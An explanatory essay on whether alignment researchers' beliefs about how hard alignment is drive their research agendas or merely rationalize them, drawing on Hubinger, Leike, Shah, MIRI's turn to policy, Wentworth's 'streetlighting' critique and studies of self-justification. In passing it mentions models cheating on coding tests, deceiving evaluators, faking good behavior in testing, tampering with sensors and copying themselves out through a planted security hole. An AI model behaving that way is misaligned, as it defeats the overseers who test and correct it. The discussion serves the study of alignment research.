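# Do beliefs about alignment difficulty drive alignment researchers' agendas, or rationalize them?

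## What would it mean for a difficulty belief to drive an agenda, or to rationalize it?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. With current systems, much of this is ordinary engineering, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a language model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated well. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may lose that ability as systems improve. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the situation to chess, where a grandmaster easily sees a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly see a grandmaster's.

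Alignment researchers disagree widely about how hard it will be to align much more capable AI systems. They also work on very different things, and a researcher's work often fits their view of the difficulty. This may be because researchers choose work they think will help or, less flatteringly, because they come to think that whatever they work on will help.

### Beliefs about difficulty

A difficulty belief is a person's estimate of how hard alignment will be for very capable AI systems. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, drew a scale that compares the problem with other human projects. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo program, to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*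 (2025) to argue that an Apollo-sized problem is entirely possible given the evidence so far. He was somewhat skeptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but thought it could be close.

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin turned Olah's idea into ten steps and matched each to the technique that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform society. Careful RLHF is enough at level 2, and no technique is enough at level 10. Martin defined difficulty as the complexity and effort it takes to guide a system's behavior "well enough" to deal with the risks, but researchers also disagree about what counts as well enough. Some want a technique that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, granted in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely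 difficult, but he thinks people only need to build a system that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about how hard alignment is, because they have different goals in mind.

A difficulty belief is also distinct from p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism, called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he thought the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. A big part of his pessimism came from his view that almost nobody was working on the central technical challenges.

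### Agendas and the difficulty they presuppose

An agenda is a sustained line of research with a stated account of how it would reduce risk. Here are four, with level numbers from Martin's scale:

- Scalable oversight researchers look for ways in which people, with help from AI, can supervise systems stronger than themselves. This is enough if capable models do learn to deceive ordinary raters but better feedback can train the deception away (levels 4 and 5).
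- Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, so that overseers can catch a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Their work matters most if feedback on behavior is not enough but the insides of a model turn out to be readable (level 6).
- Agent foundations researchers try to work out, in mathematics and philosophy, what an agent is and what it would mean to align one. The case for this is strongest if dangerous behavior would arrive too suddenly for anyone to learn from experiments (level 8).
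- Slowdown advocates in AI governance seek laws or agreements that would delay or halt the most capable systems. They have the best case if no technique will be ready in time, and at level 10 theirs is the only course left.

RLHF and its refinements sit at the easy end. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) lists the assumptions needed to rely on this kind of incremental correction, including that language models do not seem very dangerous, that progress stays generally smooth, and that it would be hard for a model to deceive people at the first attempt. Arb estimated that more than 500 people work this way, mostly on the teams that turn a raw model into a usable one. It estimated that one to ten people work on "tiling agents", a branch of theory about whether a system that rewrites itself can keep its goals. The review leaves out most work on restraining AI development,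 so it gives no comparable figure for the slowdown camp.

People can work on an agenda without holding the matching belief about alignment difficulty. Arb gave many agendas a "target case", meaning how bad a world the work should cope with, and agendas that are usually grouped together can have different target cases. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the truth, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, are both attempts to supervise a system stronger than its supervisor. Debate has a worst-case target, but weak-to-strong generalization has an average-case target in the web edition of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

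Hedging further weakens the link between belief and agenda. Martin reported that Olah advised promoting any method that goes beyond current safety practice, would otherwise go undone, and lowers risk in at least some scenarios. A person who follows that advice can work on interpretability while thinking it will probably fail. Anthropic described its research as a portfolio across optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and expected it to have the most effect in the intermediate ones. So researchers can reasonably pursue agendas that their beliefs about difficulty wouldn't predict, and when the two do match, the match needs an explanation.

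### Four routes to a match

Hanna, an invented researcher, does interpretability at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). She believes alignment is hard, but tools for looking inside models will be enough. At least four histories could have led her to this work and this belief.

Perhaps the belief came first. As a student, Hanna reads the argument that a capable model might fake good behavior during testing, and it convinces her that watching behavior isn't enough. She turns down a well-paid job in RLHF and joins an interpretability team. Her belief drives this choice, because if she had decided that RLHF was sufficient, she would have taken the other job or left the field, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that he quit a safety job because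 he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work.

The job can also come before the belief. Hanna joins the interpretability team because it has an opening and she likes the people, and she has no settled view of alignment. Three years later she has one, and she thinks the problem calls for interpretability. This is a case of influence, because the job changed her belief.

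A researcher's belief and agenda may also have a common cause, with neither leading to the other. Hanna got both her skills and her outlook from her doctoral supervisor in neuroscience, who taught his students to understand a system by taking it apart and thought AI dangerous but manageable. The common cause could equally be temperament or a circle of friends. In such cases, belief and agenda agree, but either could change without changing the other. If Hanna gave up her belief, she would go on doing interpretability because she is good at it.

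In the remaining history, filtering, Hanna already held her belief, applied everywhere, and would have accepted any offer. The lab's interviewers liked that she thought the problem was solvable. They rejected an equally skilled candidate who thought the lab shouldn't exist, and another person with that opinion was hired but resigned within the year. Hanna didn't choose the job because it fit her belief, and nobody changed their mind, yet the lab ended up full of people who think as she does. The broader term "sorting" covers both filtering and belief-driven choice, since in both cases people with different beliefs end up in different jobs.

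A belief drives an agenda if changing the belief alone, with the same skills, offers and salary, would have led the person to a different agenda. A belief rationalizes an agenda if the person chose the agenda on other grounds and adopted the belief as a reason for it. Filtering alone involves no rationalization, and a common cause involves it only if Hanna then cites the belief as her reason for doing the work. Most real careers probably mix several of these histories, and data from a single point in time on who works where and believes what would fit all of them.

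### Learning and self-justification

Research can change a researcher's beliefs about alignment difficulty through learning, which is part of its purpose, or through self-justification. Suppose Hanna spends three years looking inside models. If her tools keep finding the deception that colleagues planted in test models, she has grounds for optimism, and if they keep missing it, she has grounds for pessimism. Changing her mind because of such results is learning. In self-justification, the results hardly matter. Hanna would like her three years to have been worthwhile, so her estimate of the difficulty drifts towards one that would make them so. This is a form of motivated reasoning, an unconscious bias towards conclusions one would like to be true.

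A researcher may be learning from a result or using it to justify her work. To tell which, it helps to ask whether a different result could have shifted her belief the other way, and whether this one would shift the belief of someone with no stake in the work by about as much.

Hubinger offers a fairly clean example of learning. In a talk in early 2024, he listed three ways in which models might become misaligned and gave a probability of catastrophe for each. He gave 5–10% to the possibility that pre-training, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text, would produce a misaligned agent on its own. By late 2025 he had cut that to 1–5%, because much larger models had remained predictors. He did not count this as evidence against the danger he had rated highest, at 20–25%, which was that long training on real-world goals would select for agents that seek power. Companies, he argued,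 had done little such training. Someone looking for reassurance would probably have lowered that estimate too. However, he and his coauthors had argued in 2023 that pre-training would be the easy part, so the update also supported his earlier view.

Leike's case is harder to call. He was an optimist in 2022. Early in 2025, after a run of models that cheated on coding tests and deceived evaluators, he grew nervous enough to write an internal memo. In January 2026 he said he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence came from automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another grades what happens. By that measure Anthropic's models had improved greatly within six months, and simple fixes had worked. He seems to have been learning from evidence, since his belief moved against his interests before it moved back. But the measure, many of the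 fixes and several of the models came from his own company, and his conclusion reflects well on the team he leads. He called the measure very imperfect himself, and he wrote that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Outsiders can check some of this reasoning without knowing his motives, so they don't have to rely only on his word.

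The same questions apply to pessimists. A theorist who has worked on agent foundations for ten years has a strong incentive to find experiments on current models uninformative, and a campaigner for a slowdown needs alignment to be hard. Both can reply to each well-behaved new model that it would behave this well at this stage even if alignment were hard. They may well be right, and Anthropic has also observed that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. But their reply would fit any observation, so it is fair to ask the pessimist which result would lower her estimate, just as one asks Hanna which result would raise hers.

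### Lying, sincerity and truth

Rationalization is different from lying. If Hanna took her job for the money but tells a journalist that she took it to prevent a catastrophe, she is lying if she knows her real reason and rationalizing if she believes what she says. Asking her can't show whether she is rationalizing, because she may sincerely give the wrong reason. People can also suspect that they are rationalizing without being able to tell by introspection. Anthropic wrote of its expectation of rapid AI progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The same worry applies to beliefs about how difficult alignment is.

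The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Even if Hanna's belief that interpretability will be enough is entirely self-justification, she might still be right, since that depends on how the models work and how good the tools become. Anyone who can follow her arguments should judge them directly. The origin of her belief matters to listeners who can't follow the arguments and rely on her expert opinion, though how far they should discount that opinion is a separate question.

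### Who relies on these beliefs

Many listeners are in that position. Transformer opened its report on the state of alignment with two researchers' changes of heart. Garriga-Alonso resigned, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article called such moves reassuring, which treats the researchers' beliefs as evidence about the risk. Legislators do something similar when they invite researchers to testify. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) addressed a US Senate forum on risk and alignment as Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. A table in Arb's review lists the p(doom) stated by the leaders of five AI companies, from about 0% to 25%, alongside the companies' legal obligations.

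These beliefs also affect funding and careers. Martin argued that if alignment is easy, resources should move to misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics, and if it is very hard, they should go to building the case to stop. Work that is helpful or even necessary if alignment is easy can be disastrous if it is hard, because it makes a system look aligned while the real problem stays hidden. Martin attributed a common complaint in the field to uncertainty about difficulty: "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities."

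How researchers came to their beliefs also affects how much an outsider can learn from their agreement. If a hundred researchers at frontier labs each looked at the evidence and concluded that alignment is tractable, their agreement is considerable evidence that it is. If the labs mostly hired people who already thought so, the agreement reflects hiring more than the difficulty of alignment, and the hundredth opinion adds almost nothing to the first. The same holds for a hundred pessimists at organizations that campaign for a halt.

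## What is the case that beliefs about difficulty decide the agenda?

The simplest explanation for the match between researchers' beliefs and their work is the one researchers usually give. They want to lower the risk from AI, so they picked the work that would help most if they are right about how hard alignment is. That would also be the sensible way to choose for anyone who really wants to lower the risk.

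### From a belief to an agenda

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglect. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, and tractability is how much progress more work would bring. Neglect matters because the hundredth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the tenth.

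A belief about difficulty changes all of these. If alignment is easy, companies will probably solve it in the ordinary course of business, so extra research adds little. If it is extremely hard, solving it would be hugely valuable, but a few more researchers are unlikely to manage it in time. The case for technical work is therefore strongest at intermediate difficulty. The belief also affects how neglected the problem seems. Someone who thinks refinements of RLHF will be enough can see hundreds of people working on the problem, while Soares, who thinks the central challenges lie elsewhere, saw almost nobody working on them.

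An example with invented numbers shows how a belief about alignment difficulty can settle a choice of agenda. Suppose Hanna can spend next year on better feedback training, on interpretability or on campaigning for a slowdown. The table shows how much each option would lower the probability of catastrophe, in chances per million, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be.

| Hanna's work | Alignment is easy | Moderately hard | Extremely hard |
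|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Slowdown campaign | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Hanna doesn't know which column is correct, so she weights each by how likely she thinks it is and adds up each row. If she gives the columns 30%, 50% and 20%, interpretability is worth 3.2, the campaign 2.0 and feedback training 1.1. If she gives them 5%, 25% and 70%, the campaign comes first with 4.0, against 2.2 for interpretability. At 70%, 25% and 5%, feedback training beats interpretability by 1.65 to 1.55. Her values and skills are the same each time, so the answer changes only because her belief about difficulty does.

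With the same numbers, Hanna's belief about difficulty can change a lot without changing what she should do. Interpretability beats the campaign whenever 6*m* + *h* is larger than 2*m* + 5*h*, where *m* and *h* are the probabilities that alignment is moderately and extremely hard. This simplifies to *m* being larger than *h*. Hanna could go from 50% and 20% to 40% and 35%, a large shift towards pessimism, and rightly stay in interpretability. If she were also four times as good at interpretability as the table assumes, she should leave for the campaign only if she thought extreme difficulty more than 22 times as likely as moderate difficulty. So a researcher can do this calculation honestly and still have an agenda that her difficulty belief does not drive, because no realistic change in the belief would change her choice.

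### What belief-driven choice should leave behind

If difficulty beliefs do decide agendas, careers should show it in ways that self-justification would be less likely to produce.

If beliefs about difficulty decide the agenda, researchers should have held those beliefs before they chose the work, and ideally put them in writing. When their beliefs change enough to matter, their agendas should soon change in the direction the new belief favors. A person who is rationalizing would more likely keep the agenda and find a new reason for it. Researchers should also sometimes give up money, status or skills that took years to acquire in order to act on their beliefs. Taking a well-paid job that fits a belief is weak evidence, since the researcher might have taken it anyway.

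None of these signs is conclusive. Hanna's early belief might come from the same supervisor who taught her the skills. An agenda might change because the work failed, and the belief might change only later. Taking a lower salary can earn someone a lot of respect among friends who share the belief. But if someone's history shows all of these signs, it is hard to argue that they made up the belief after choosing their agenda.

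### The reasons researchers give

Euan McLean held 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and wrote them up in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. He looked for a range of opinions, backgrounds and seniority, but also for people he could easily reach, so he warned that the sample might not represent the field. Everyone he interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. He approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, but none was available, so the interviews don't include its camp.

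McLean asked which research direction would most reduce existential risk, and how. Six people favored interpretability, but two spoke against it. Four favored black-box evaluations, which test a model by its outward behavior, and four wanted more work to help governments govern AI.

Several other researchers reasoned much as Hanna did. Hubinger thought deception was the main danger and interpretability was the only way to rule it out entirely. Ben Cottier wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies, so he wanted to buy time and focused on how a watchdog might detect large training runs. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and worried more about extreme inequality, so she wanted more open-source AI to spread power. Ajeya Cotra's reasoning had less to do with difficulty. She wanted more black-box evaluations relative to interpretability because they might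 supply 85% of what people need, while interpretability needed breakthroughs that might not come in time.

Other answers barely involved difficulty. Richard Ngo favored basic science because understanding things almost always helps. When McLean asked how it would help, Ngo replied that he could make up answers but mostly tried not to. Hubinger said that the best work was now all empirical, although theory had been the best option a few years earlier, when there were no highly capable general models to experiment on. That change required better models but no new estimate of how hard alignment is.

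Holly Elmore, who argued for public outreach and regulation, accused the field of motivated reasoning. She said people in AI safety wanted the solution to be technical, so they convinced themselves that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world. Her charge applies equally to campaigners like herself. McLean's interviews can't settle whether she is right, because he asked people what they thought, not how they had come to do their jobs. He also asked them to reason for themselves instead of deferring to others, which probably brought out good arguments whether or not those arguments had ever influenced anyone's choice of work.

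Rohin Shah has explained the link between his beliefs and his plans in more detail. He leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed him for its podcast in December 2025, and the host, Rob Wiblin, summarized him as thinking that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. Shah granted that developers might accidentally train a model to deceive them. But they train models on tasks that last a month at most, so he would expect such a model to cheat for a good score that month, not to have the long-range ambitions needed to take over the world. He also expects many of the problems to show up early enough for people to work on them.

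These beliefs shape his team's plans. Shah assumes that AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the computing power and labor that go into them, so the team usually looks three months to five years ahead and doesn't try to solve every problem a superintelligence might bring. He also sees little need to prepare now for AI systems that will do alignment research, because he thinks this research is mostly ordinary machine learning. If so, systems that speed up capabilities work should speed up alignment work about as much. Someone who expected a sudden jump in capabilities, or thought alignment needed a different kind of science, would have to reject both plans.

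Shah was also optimistic before he took his job. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him in 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, mainly because people would fix problems as they came up. He gave much the same reason in 2025. In between, in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he cited the fact that planes don't crash as one reason he was a little more optimistic. So he can't have become optimistic because of the job, though it may have helped him stay optimistic.

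He also gave little weight to some convenient evidence. When Wiblin asked whether the good behavior of current models reassured him, he said not particularly, because he had always worried about systems whose reasoning people can't follow. He said that catching a model planting a security hole in order to copy itself out of the company would change his mind.

Shah's preference for practical research is harder to trace to his optimism. He advises outsiders to bring companies a solution or a measurement, in the simplest form that works, because one change to a model like Gemini can break something unrelated and a company can take on only a few safety improvements at a time. This is good advice however hard alignment is. He also argues for joining a company safety team because such teams probably do more than anyone else to determine how safe AI systems are on a technical level, and a pessimist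 could join for the same reason. Since Shah expects alignment research to keep pace with capabilities and fears that governance won't, his beliefs might seem to point him towards governance. He did name speeding up governance as one of two things he would do if he had to change careers. His belief about difficulty explains his planning horizon well, but it explains his choice to do technical work at Google DeepMind much less well.

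### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI changed its agenda after its leaders became more pessimistic. In 2017 it began a research program to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", and that he and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly for a field with a deadline. In 2023 MIRI turned to public communication and policy, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about such an agreement. A member of its communications team told Roko, a forum user, that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

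The order of events supports belief-driven choice, because MIRI's leaders had put their pessimism on record more than two years before the organization turned to policy. But pessimism alone didn't lead them there. In December 2020 they were already gloomy about their own research and most of the alternatives, yet all three strategies they were considering involved more research. The public's response was new in 2023. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* recounted that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and that senators listened and took notes while experts gave their p(doom). In terms of Hanna's table, MIRI put more weight on the extremely hard column, but it also raised the numbers in the slowdown row.

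MIRI's history includes a cleaner case. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI switched to alignment. A change of belief seems to have reversed the organization's purpose, though this is MIRI's own account, given two decades later, and Elmore complained to McLean that MIRI never gave up the goal of building AGI. Since then MIRI has moved from community building to agent foundations, then to engineering-heavy research and then to policy. Its leaders seem to have thought alignment was hard throughout, both before and after neural networks took over the field. Duncan Sabien, an employee, wrote in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser that the choice between neural networks and older, hand-coded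 AI had never been a crux for its view. Because the belief that alignment is hard stayed roughly the same, it can't explain why the agenda kept changing.

A less flattering reading of the recent turn is that MIRI may have judged both alignment research and outreach too much by its own results. It lost hope in research after its own had failed, and gained hope in outreach after its own had gone fairly well. Soares, though, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the project had failed because the problem was hard, because the theory was flawed or because his team had carried it out badly. A commenter on the 2024 update argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was not overwhelming evidence that others would fail.

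Not everyone at MIRI drew the same conclusion. Lisa Thiergart added a dissent to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and that over the next one to three years MIRI would achieve more by influencing decision-makers at the labs than by hoping for substantial regulation. She could believe this without thinking alignment was any easier than her colleagues did.

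The turn had drawbacks for MIRI, which counts in favor of its own explanation. A commenter on MIRI's update welcomed the turn but pointed out that the organization may have hired its staff for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and that policy work might need quite different skills. Another commenter, apparently on the staff, wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that people won't solve alignment in time. If so, the belief drives the agenda. However, this is a person's own report of what they would have done, and psychologists have good reasons to be wary of such reports.

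### How far to trust stated reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their own choices. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested that it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own responses closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. They concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a common-sense theory of what would cause such a choice.

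Choice blindness is a more startling result. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of those trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap in the rejected face. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than about a quarter even counting suspicions they reported afterwards. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices.

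People judged these faces in seconds and had no stake in them, but later work found the same effect on more serious matters. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions, and 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals. Many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had just said.

Choosing a job is still very different from choosing between photographs. Someone who weighs an offer for months talks it over with friends, writes applications and turns other jobs down, and would certainly notice if the job were switched for another. Deliberation probably helps too, since people in the 2005 experiment who could look at the faces for as long as they liked caught more of the switches than people who had only a few seconds. The experimenters also created the false reasons by swapping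 the photographs, so their percentages don't measure how often a researcher's stated reasons for taking a job are false.

The stockings are a closer parallel, because those shoppers knew which pair they had picked but not what had influenced the choice. A researcher can remember every step of a decision and still not know how much it mattered that a friend was on the team, or that this lab happened to call first. Months of deliberation may make such influences easier to see, but they also leave more time to come up with a respectable justification.

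Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people report a cause correctly when it is both noticeable and plausible. A belief about difficulty is both. Researchers who chose their agenda because of such a belief will therefore name it as their reason, but so will many who didn't. An outsider who knew only that Hanna works on interpretability could guess most of what she would say about alignment, so we learn little from hearing her say it. Shah recalled in his interview that when Google DeepMind asked its researchers what had changed their minds about safety, all but perhaps one named some improvement in capabilities, such as GPT-4. They may all have been right about themselves, or GPT-4 may be the answer anyone would give. Either way, they were explaining why they took safety more seriously, not how hard they thought alignment would be.

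A stated reason is stronger evidence if the person wrote it down before making the choice or if it is awkward for them to admit. Soares's report that his project had largely failed is awkward, and it predates MIRI's turn to policy by more than two years. Shah's 90% estimate from 2019 predates his job at a frontier lab, though it was hardly awkward for an applicant to one. Most of the answers McLean collected have neither advantage, because he asked people for their current views, and many of them were already doing the kind of work they recommended.

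## How far do skills, visible progress and sunk costs decide what researchers work on?

Researchers may recommend their own kind of work because their beliefs about alignment led them to it, or for more ordinary reasons. People tend to stick with work they are good at, work that produces visible results, and work they have already spent years on.

John Wentworth (2024), who works on alignment theory, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that something like this has happened to the whole field. He published the piece on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers often argue. In an old joke, a drunk man looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is, although he lost them in the park. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are "streetlighting" too, by working on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He took this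 as given and linked to arguments for it, because he mainly wanted to explain how it came about. His two explanations, selection and flinching, have very different implications for whether researchers are rationalizing.

### Selection by visible progress

Wentworth thinks selection explains most of it. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, with new computer science degrees and a few months on a training program or a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check for themselves. For example, if a system that guards a vault has tampered with the camera, the picture will look fine even when the vault is empty. Bob works on debate.

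After a few months, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard. She sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance (technical work that supports AI regulation). Bob has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, but how much it improves humanity's chances is very hard to measure.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half to work on a hard problem and half on an easier one. Two years later, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second are still working on their problem. That leaves 5 people on the hard problem and 40 on the easier one, so the easier problem's share has risen from 50% to 89%. Suppose also that everyone who chose the hard problem gave a 70% chance that alignment is extremely difficult, and everyone else gave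 30%. The average estimate among those who remain is then 34%, down from 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Nobody in this story is rationalizing. Alice's move even looks driven by belief, because she changed her agenda when she learned that her problem was harder than she had thought. Bob may sincerely believe that debate will help, and he may be right. Wentworth noted that, if selection is the explanation, it is "totally possible" that the easy things are the right things to focus on. Selection would fill the field with people working on easy problems whether or not those problems matter, so the number of people working on a problem is weak evidence of its importance.

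Alice and Bob's own results are also weak evidence about whether ELK and debate can work. Suppose a newcomer would get toy results on debate 90% of the time if debate will eventually work on very capable systems, and 80% of the time if it won't. If Bob started at 50%, his results should move him only to 53%. Suppose a newcomer would get stuck on ELK 90% of the time if it has a solution, and 98% of the time if it doesn't. Alice, who also started at 50%, should then drop only to 48%. She may be right that she is making no progress, but most people would be stuck after a few months on a hard problem that somebody later solves. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly objected that nobody has shown that ELK or debate can't work, and that people may be giving up on such ideas at the first apparent hurdle.

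Selection can also hide what Alice learned. People write up successes more readily than failures, so newcomers may hear about Bob's results but never about Alice's reasons for leaving. Another commenter compared this to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers wasted a lot of effort repeating experiments that others hadn't reported because they had failed.

Leo Gao, another researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed but thought alignment had a worse problem, that the poor work is also the work that spreads. Gao pointed to language models, where many academics long dismissed the approach of simply making models bigger. When the paper on scaling laws came out, describing how performance improves with size, hardly anyone noticed it. The field adopted scaling anyway, so a field can apparently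 reward the wrong work for years and still recover. But that happened because the bigger models were visibly better. Alignment researchers don't yet have a comparable way to see whether a method will hold up on systems more capable than people, so their field might take much longer to correct itself.

### Flinching

Selection acts on people who have already tried a problem, but Wentworth thinks newcomers also turn away from hard problems before they have properly tried. Carol, his third invented newcomer, starts to read about ELK and notices that if a system can tamper with the sensors, people can't detect its faults. They then can't fix the faults and try again, and they lose the feedback they would need for training. Carol wonders for a moment whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real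 problem. She sees no way to start, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

She only comes up with reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem easier and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version will still be useful progress, or that she only hopes to align near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work helps to align a superintelligence, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

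So rationalization occurs only in some cases of flinching. Carol rationalizes when she invents a reason for a choice she has already made, but not when she never thinks about the question, because then she has no reason that could be wrong.

Wentworth wrote in the comments that the researchers he talks to usually defend the claim that their research is valuable, not that it can solve alignment. When he explains why their work won't be enough, they tend to agree that the other problems exist and reply that the work may be part of a bigger solution. If he is right, Carol can go on believing that alignment is extremely hard while rationalizing her belief about how much her own work helps. A survey that only asked her how difficult alignment is would miss this.

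Some readers doubted that people flinch like this. One argued that the field rewards anyone who points out a new difficulty, and that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that made sense as an attack on the main problem. Another replied that flinching certainly happens, because five years earlier people would say more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would therefore work on something else and try to get funding for it. But people who say this aren't rationalizing, since they know why they chose their work. A third reader had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years and found that the vast majority did tractable, comfortable work. Flinching would produce this pattern, but so would selection or a sensible division of labor.

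Wentworth's claim about flinching is hard to test because he thinks a person who flinches can always find a rationalization, and will find another if someone argues them out of it. A researcher with a good reason for doing easy work would therefore look just like one with an excuse. The pessimist's reply to well-behaved models has the same weakness, since it would fit any observation. A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* criticized its "armchair psychologizing" about opponents, which is weak evidence about any particular researcher. Wentworth did warn readers that he was speculating, and he apologized to the researchers concerned.

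He did make one testable claim, that people who can see a way into a hard problem don't flinch from it. If he's right, giving Carol the right knowledge should bring her back to ELK. If it doesn't, something else must be keeping her away.

### When it is sensible to look where the light is

A critic who reviewed Wentworth's piece about a year after it came out still thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritizing tractable problems. On this view, working on tractable problems is a mistake only if people forget to ask whether those problems are also relevant.

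Two of Carol's supposed excuses are also ordinary ways of solving problems. Adding an assumption can help a researcher understand what makes a problem hard, and engineers have often solved an easier version of a complicated problem first, although somebody eventually has to solve the hard version. The critic added that many of the "core hard problems" on pessimists' lists are observations, such as that nobody knows what happens inside a large neural network. Before researchers can make progress, someone has to turn the observation into a well-defined task, such as editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

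Theorists also disagree about what the hard problems are. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's view. If most people are wrong about where the difficulty lies, someone who persists with what seems to be the hard problem may spend years on one that doesn't matter. The critic guessed that such persistence had done about as much harm as streetlighting. His example was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, which he thought had once taken up around 30% of researchers' time, though he wasn't sure of the figure.

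Much of this disagreement is about time. Wentworth told Gao that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. A theorist who shares his frustration thought the field would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from easier ones, but that this would take a very long time. Shah, who expects fairly smooth progress and early warnings, has much less reason to skip the easier problems. So the ease of Bob's problem isn't enough to show that he is streetlighting, because that also depends on how many years he has and how suddenly the danger will arrive.

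Wentworth suggested that it is better to ask whether a piece of work would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem and much else had changed as a result. This is a fair question for Bob. If he says that debate is one part of a bigger solution, he should have some idea of the other parts, because otherwise he can't know whether his part will fit. It is also a fair question for a theorist, who may prove theorems about idealized agents that turn out to have little to do with the systems companies build.

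### Skills as a common cause

Wentworth blamed the flinching mainly on recruitment. He thought university clubs linked to effective altruism had become the main route into alignment, and that they brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who weren't skilled enough to see how to approach the hardest problems. He wanted the field to recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc.

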